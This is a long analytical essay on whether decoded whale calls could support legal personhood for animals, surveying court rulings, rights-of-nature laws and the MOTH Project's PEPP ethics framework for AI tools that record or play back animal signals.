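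Cecilia the chimpanzee won her case without any translation of her communication, while Happy the elephant lost hers despite extensive evidence about her mind. The two courts differed mainly over what makes someone a legal person. Decoded whale calls might persuade a judge who shares Judge Mauricio's view in Cecilia's case, but might make no difference to one who shares the New York court's view. Mauricio's view has so far been less common. Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues count ten later cases, of which seven failed.

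### Who may sue

The authors quote the legal scholar Gary Francione, who holds that a legal right makes no sense without standing to assert it. American judges do not always treat the two as inseparable. In *Cetacean Community v. George W. Bush* (2004), Judge William Fletcher wrote for a federal appeals court that "animals have many legal rights," citing the laws against cruelty among other things, but held that whales could not sue.

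The only plaintiff in that case was the Cetacean Community, a self-appointed lawyer's name for all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. The lawyer wanted the government to review the Navy's use of a powerful low-frequency sonar in wartime. The same court had once written that an endangered Hawaiian bird, the palila, "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right". Fletcher dismissed this as a rhetorical flourish, since people and organisations had also been plaintiffs in the palila's case and nobody had disputed their standing.

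He asked separately whether the Constitution allows an animal to sue and whether any statute lets it. He saw no constitutional barrier to Congress authorising a suit in an animal's name, since companies, ships and infants can be parties to lawsuits. But the Endangered Species Act lets a "person" sue, and its definition of that word does not include animals. He also found no permission in the Marine Mammal Protection Act or the other statutes in the case.

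Congress could therefore let whales sue through a human representative without first deciding whether they have language. Until it does, decoding cannot give them standing under these Acts, because the wording of the statutes prevents it. If Congress did act, decoded calls could help prove that a particular whale had suffered an injury. The representative might also learn from them what the whales wanted, which the lawyer in 2004 could not ask.

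### Rights that need no language

Ecuador's constitutional rights of nature avoid most of these problems. In November 2021, the country's Constitutional Court ruled that particular places hold these rights, and prohibited mining in the Los Cedros forest. In January 2022, in a case about a monkey called Estrellita, it ruled that all wild animals hold them too. Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues date the Estrellita ruling to January 2021, but its case number ends in 22.

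Neither ruling depended on a capacity for language, which a forest lacks. New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and Panama recognised rights for sea turtles in 2023. The authors attribute much of this movement to Indigenous peoples, many of whom regard all living things as persons. Under such laws, a whale would have rights whether or not anyone had decoded its calls, though decoded calls might help to show that someone had violated those rights.

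In March 2024, Indigenous leaders from New Zealand, Tahiti and the Cook Islands signed He Whakaputanga Moana, or Declaration for the Ocean, which recognises whales as legal persons. The declaration may carry great authority in the communities whose leaders signed it, but national governments did not sign it. A shipping company would not have to obey it, and a national court would not have to treat a whale as a person, unless the country concerned changed its own law. Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues overstate its force when they call it a treaty and write that the campaign for whale personhood has "borne fruit in law", since they themselves say only that it promises to encourage domestic legislation.

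### Likeness to humans

A legal test based on language would favour the animals most like us and do nothing for an octopus that suffers. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that the capacity to suffer should matter, not the ability to reason, and lawmakers sometimes follow that approach. The British government decided in 2021 to include octopuses, crabs and lobsters in its law on animal sentience, after a review of more than three hundred scientific studies.

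Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They ask why animals must resemble humans before people protect them, and whether animals must "articulate their suffering" when people already understand the injuries they cause. They say they cannot definitively answer these questions and hope readers will do so through their actions. They add that whales are only an example and that their conclusions extend to other species.

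That is candid, but their distinction between capacity and content allows a better reply. Learning what whales' calls mean could reveal needs quite unlike ours, and a court could consider those needs without comparing whales to people. Even so, the first animals to benefit would be those whose signals people can record and interpret, though silent animals might be suffering just as much.

The objection applies more strongly to *If We Could Talk to the Animals* (2024), a law review essay by Torrance, a law professor, and Tomlinson, a professor of informatics, who disclose that they wrote it with ChatGPT. They propose that any being capable of the necessary communication should qualify for legal rights, whereas Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues mostly treat communication as evidence of something else, such as suffering or a sense of duty. Torrance and Tomlinson call their standard objective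 and say it would be one route to rights among others, so an animal that doesn't meet it might still qualify in another way.

They do not say how much communication is necessary. The criteria they propose include expressing preferences, showing self-awareness and taking part in social interactions, and they suggest considering abilities from basic expressions of pain upwards. How many animals qualify would depend on where lawmakers set the threshold. If a cry of pain were enough, a vast number of animals would qualify and the standard would amount to a test of suffering, but if a language were required, perhaps only humans would pass.

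They propose bolder institutions than anything in the 2025 article: a charter of whales' rights called the "Magna Carta Cetacea", and a "United Species" body attached to the United Nations. They are also too confident about the science. They write that CETI has already deciphered "vital, specific meanings" in some codas, but their example, that clans identify themselves by their codas, concerns dialect.

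Torrance and Tomlinson warn that lawmakers might grant "hallucinogenic rights" because an AI system had misinterpreted the whales, and they want courts to set standards for checking translations. They also argue that if an accurate translation showed that the whales prefer no contact with humans, respecting the whales' autonomy would probably mean leaving them alone.

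## Consent, control of recordings and precaution

People can harm animals while recording them or by misusing what the recordings reveal. MOTH wrote the PEPP Framework to limit both dangers. It applies to nonhuman animal communication technologies (NACTs), MOTH's name for tools that record, interpret or imitate animal signals.

In US waters, the Marine Mammal Protection Act's ban on harassment already covers a loudspeaker that could disrupt whales' behaviour, whatever it plays. The MOTH Project's draft of December 2024 was therefore too sweeping when it said that no laws or principles governed NACTs beyond the oversight of institutional animal care and use committees, which review animal research at universities and similar bodies. Rodríguez-Garavito was closer to the truth in *Listening, Not Controlling*, which made the narrower claim that nothing specifically regulates the use of machine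 learning to record and study animal communication. The committees have no authority over a tour operator or an app developer, and a silent hydrophone does not harass whales, so the Act does not control what happens to its recordings.

### Harms from recording and playback

The report that accompanies the framework, *Listening to Our Animal Kin*, describes physical, mental, relational and ecological harms, according to Bioneers' *Listening Is Not Neutral* (2025). Tagging and repeated approaches can injure or exhaust an animal, and constant monitoring may cause chronic stress. Interfering with calls might also weaken the bonds within a group, and the effects might spread to other species. The ecological harms are the most speculative, since most projects so far only listen.

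Playback, in which researchers play recorded or synthetic sounds to animals to see how they respond, is more worrying. Mongabay's *Scientists call for ethics rules as AI fuels animal communication research* (2026) describes a case in which researchers played elephants the call of a dead relative. The family called and searched for her, and her daughter kept calling for days. This is an anecdote about one family, but it shows that even a real recording can distress animals if nobody has considered what it will mean to them.

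Other people might deliberately use playback to control animals. The biologist Vittorio Baglione used AI to sort the calls of carrion crows and identified one that summons others to defend a nest. He fears that hunters could use it to lure the birds, according to a Bloomberg interview that the radio commentator Namer (2026) summarises. The late Karen Bakker, who wrote a book on animal sound and digital technology, warned on KUOW's *Digital Doctor Dolittle* that such tools might "lure every animal on the planet to their deaths". That is an exaggeration, but a hunter needs only one call that works, so the danger arises long before anyone can translate a conversation.

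Rodríguez-Garavito gives the example of tour operators who use playback to draw whales towards their boats. Bioneers mentions military users who might turn animals into weapons, and Faunalytics' *The Ethics Of Using AI To Talk To Animals* warns that AI translation could obscure suffering on factory farms. A farm might, for instance, advertise that software rates its hens as content. Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues concede that no single organisation can control what these industries do with the research.

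### The four pillars

PEPP stands for Prepare, Engage, Prevent and Protect. Each of these four pillars has three principles, which draw on children's rights, Indigenous rights, wildlife research and AI regulation, among other fields.

- Prepare covers what researchers should do before they start. They need a rigorous scientific design, and clear rules on ethics and on what will happen to the data.
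- Engage asks them to consult widely, including with conservation experts and Indigenous people who have long relationships with the animals. Rodríguez-Garavito cites CETI's practice of giving its equipment to the community in Dominica when its studies end.
- Prevent applies the precautionary principle, and makes those who introduce a risk responsible for justifying it.
- Protect concerns the animals' autonomy, dignity and best interests, including when these conflict with what researchers want.

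The 2024 draft was longer than the final version, with eighteen principles in five pillars. Project CETI's *Legal & Ethical Principles for NACTs* (2025) lists those pillars as procedural responsibilities, the interests of the animal, prevention, implementation and the remediation of harms. In the final version, consultation has its own pillar, but implementation and remediation no longer do. Bioneers describes the duty to monitor harms and address them urgently as applying throughout the framework. Remedies therefore remain part of it but are less prominent, which is unfortunate because whales cannot complain if a project fails to provide them.

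### Whether whales can consent

Consent to research normally requires that people understand what the researchers propose and freely agree to it. Researchers cannot explain a recording in terms a whale would understand, because they are making the recordings to find out what codas mean to whales. Asking permission would also involve playing sounds to the whale, which is one of the things that most needs permission. Even a good translation might fail, since whales may have no concept of a stored recording.

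Szydlowski et al. (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Privacy and Consent* that researchers should consider privacy and consent for each individual being. Individual consent would also be difficult for CETI to obtain because its fixed hydrophones pick up any whale that calls within range, and one whale's agreement could not cover the others.

Some ethicists also think that recording may violate animals' privacy. In a 2026 article that Namer quotes, they define an interest in privacy as an interest in "controlling how you appear to others" and argue that many animals' complex social lives suggest they have one. A sperm whale may well care what other whales know about it, but it is harder to see how a recording it never learns of could frustrate that interest unless somebody acts on the information. The case for protecting whales' privacy therefore depends mainly on what people might do with the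 data.

Since researchers cannot obtain consent, the 2024 draft recommends that they rely instead on voluntary participation, watch for unwillingness or distress, and stop when they see it. This works reasonably well for boats, since a whale can swim away from one. It works less well for tags, which a drone attaches before the whale can refuse, and it fails for silent recording, because the whale does not know it is being recorded. Staying put is also weak evidence of willingness, as the Cook Inlet belugas showed. In a playback experiment, even a whale that swims eagerly towards the loudspeaker has not agreed to take part, because it presumably thinks it is approaching another whale.

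Alternatively, people could decide on the whales' behalf. Scientists know the animals best, but they also want the data. Rodríguez-Garavito recalls that CETI discussed at one of its meetings whether to put whales' interests before researchers', and thinks those present reached a consensus in favour. That is to CETI's credit, but an independent body would be a better judge of a particular experiment. The draft requires researchers to consider independent expert knowledge, which is a weaker safeguard than giving an outsider the power to refuse an experiment.

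Some Indigenous communities already regard themselves as speaking for animals. Global Justice Ecology Project's leaflet *Who Speaks for Nature?* warns that AI controlled by technology billionaires could displace Indigenous peoples' authority to interpret what nature needs. The Engage pillar responds to part of this concern by bringing Indigenous knowledge into the research, but the people consulted do not necessarily have the power to stop it.

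The general public could have a say too. The Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that develops AI to decode animal communication, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to survey 1,057 people in 67 countries and eight languages. Participants answered poll questions, wrote their own responses and voted on one another's (*What the World Thinks About AI and Animal Communication*, 2025). Such a survey can reveal concerns that researchers have missed, but it cannot show what whales would choose, and an average of about sixteen people per country is too few to represent national opinion.

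### The best interests of the animal

The framework's most promising substitute for consent is the best-interests standard from children's rights. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration" in decisions that affect the child. MOTH's draft would require researchers to identify an animal's physical, psychological and communal interests, weigh short-term and long-term effects, and change or halt a project that risked harming those interests.

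This standard avoids the circularity of asking for consent, because people can know that exhaustion is bad for a whale without knowing what its codas mean. Rodríguez-Garavito acknowledges that some children's rights advocates and some animal advocates object to likening animals to children. The two cases also differ in practice, because adults have been children themselves, and most children grow up and can say whether adults decided well.

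Rodríguez-Garavito also goes further than the Convention. He would place a whale's well-being above competing human interests, whereas the Convention's phrase "a primary consideration" allows other considerations to prevail. His version gives researchers less room for excuses, but it does not resolve conflicts between whales' interests. A tag might annoy the whale that carries it and produce evidence that later gets a shipping lane moved away from its clan. If only the tagged whale's interests count, much of CETI's work is hard to justify. If the clan's interests also count, researchers may impose a small burden on one animal for the sake of others, which ethics committees would question if the subject were a child. The draft mentions both individual and communal interests but does not specify how to weigh them against each other.

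The claim that research benefits whales also needs evidence. Ryan and Bossert (2024), in *Dr. Doolittle uses AI*, examined the ethical challenges of decoding whale calls before MOTH published its draft. They present decoding as one use of AI in conservation among others, such as preventing poaching. People can judge an anti-poaching system by whether fewer animals die. Researchers who justify tagging whales for a decoding project by its benefits to the whales should likewise be able to explain what those benefits are and when they might arrive.

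### Who controls the recordings

The organisation that makes a recording usually decides who can hear it. Rodríguez-Garavito complains that developers often treat animal recordings like any other data, training AI models on them without safeguards on ownership, consent or use. The MOTH Project's draft would require rules to protect recordings against misuse, including "cyber-poaching", in which people exploit digital data to find animals. Decisions about data would have to serve the animals' best interests. A laboratory could therefore share codas with scientists studying ship noise but should not sell them to a company that wants to attract whales for tourists.

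The draft also calls for respect for Indigenous and traditional communities' intellectual property. The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, go further. They call for data to bring collective benefit and for Indigenous peoples to have authority to control data about themselves. Collective benefit is easy to apply to whales, but authority to control is harder because whales cannot refuse a request for data. People would have to exercise that authority for them, which again raises the question of who should represent the whales.

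MOTH has tested a related idea in Ecuador. In 2024 it petitioned the country's copyright office to recognise the Los Cedros forest as co-author of "Song of the Cedars", which Rodríguez-Garavito, the musician Cosmo Sheldrake and others had composed there using the forest's sounds. The Constitutional Court had already upheld the rights of nature in Los Cedros. Co-authorship would acknowledge the forest's contribution, and might let a human representative object to some uses of the song. It is a poor model for whale recordings, though, because copyright protects creative works, while the main danger to whales is that someone could use a coda to deceive them, and crediting the whale would not make that less harmful.

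Keeping the recordings secret would protect whales from some misuse but make the science harder to check. Rendell suspects that the vowel patterns may be artefacts of the recordings, and outside researchers need the data to test this properly. A reasonable compromise is to release the sounds but withhold recent locations. Some elephant-tracking programmes already share live positions with officials but not the public. However, anyone who finds whales some other way could still play the codas to them through a loudspeaker. Laboratories could limit access to researchers who agree not to do this, but they would have little control once someone had copied the files or trained a model on them.

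### When to hold back

Versions of the precautionary principle differ in strictness. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under MOTH's stricter draft, people should refrain from using a NACT where it threatens serious or irreversible harm to an ecosystem, a group of animals or even one animal, and some technologies should never be built. Rodríguez-Garavito went further in his talk, saying that researchers who are uncertain about the effects of their work should abstain.

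Taken literally, that last version would stop CETI's research, since nobody can be certain that a tag has no lasting effect on a whale. The draft's version is easier to defend because it requires a threat of serious harm. Bioneers adds that those who introduce a risk must justify it, so a whale's defenders would not have to prove that a device was dangerous. It is unclear how much evidence the developers would need and who would judge it.

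Holding back can also do harm. If decoded calls could persuade a government to reduce ocean noise, whales would suffer from a delay, and a rule based only on the risks of research would not account for that. The case for precaution is strongest for a device whose main use is to influence animals and whose makers cannot control the buyers, such as an app that lets tourists broadcast whale calls. A microphone that warned ships of nearby whales would be much easier to justify.

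### A proposal to play synthetic codas

Suppose researchers wanted to play AI-generated codas to sperm whales off Dominica, using the 1+1+3 rhythm in its a-form and its i-form, to see whether the whales reacted differently. The experiment would be much like the one with vervet alarm calls, and it could supply the evidence that Rendell finds missing.

Beguš's neural network can already generate codas. The network is small, and Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues estimate that training it emitted about as much carbon as driving a car twenty miles. CETI has used it to analyse codas, but a modest laboratory could probably build a similar one for playback.

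Under Prepare, the researchers would have to decide in advance how loud to play the codas, which reactions to count as evidence and when to stop. They would also need to know what they were playing, which would be hard because a synthetic coda might contain features that whales notice and people do not. It might even resemble the voice of a whale in the training recordings that has since died, and so repeat what happened to the elephants.

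Engage would require them to consult independent whale biologists and people in Dominica, who might ask whether researchers could learn the same thing by listening. They could to some extent, as Sharma and colleagues did when studying responses to codas with an extra click. But in natural exchanges the situation changes along with the coda, so it is hard to tell which one the whales are reacting to. Scientists value playback because it separates the two.

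The proposal would fail under Prevent, at least for now, because the researchers would have to justify a risk they could not adequately describe. The 2025 article reaches the same conclusion. It notes that models could produce realistic codas and even replies, much as a chatbot does, although nobody fully understands what the models have learned. It recommends that AI "should be limited to listening" until people better understand how it works.

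Protect raises the objection that the experiment would deceive the whales and that its immediate benefit would go to the researchers. A better understanding of the model would not remove this objection. Using real recordings would avoid uncertainty about what a model had added, but it would still mislead the whales, and the authors regard conventional playback as risky too. Under the best-interests standard, a small experiment might eventually be acceptable if independent reviewers thought the answer would help protect whales and the disturbance would be brief.

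CETI has so far followed this cautious approach. Rodríguez-Garavito reports that peer reviewers have asked it to play back whale sounds to check its interpretations, and that it refused because playback might interfere with the whales' natural behaviour. This limits the evidence available to the legal project, because the framework discourages the kind of experiment most likely to show what codas mean.

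### A voluntary framework

Mongabay reports that adoption of PEPP is voluntary, and that its authors point to human rights and Indigenous rights standards that began as non-binding principles and later became enforceable. Gruber says that agreeing on shared standards now would make formal international guidelines feasible. That may be true, but governments would still have to write and enforce the guidelines.

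The framework is arguably too weak, because people likely to misuse animal calls are the least likely to sign up to a voluntary code. The 2025 article partly concedes this, saying that guardrails alone cannot address all the risks of AI and calling for regulations as well. The reviewers who asked for playback would presumably find the framework too strict, but the case for that is weaker.

Some scientists are already pursuing two-way communication. Gizmodo's *AI Is Deciphering Animal Speech* reports that Google and the Wild Dolphin Project have introduced DolphinGemma, a model that can generate dolphin-like sounds, and that the project's researchers have a prototype system for two-way interaction with dolphins. One prize rewards the deception that makes playback troubling. Namer reports that the private equity billionaire Jeremy Coller funds the $10 million prize, which is for communicating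 with an animal without the animal realising that it is dealing with humans.

As of late 2026, no organisation outside the partnership appears to have formally adopted PEPP. The closest to adoption is a collaboration with Interspecies Internet, a network of people who study communication between species. The network's *Building the Future of Interspecies Communication* describes the collaboration as ongoing and says the network held a virtual workshop on PEPP for its research community.
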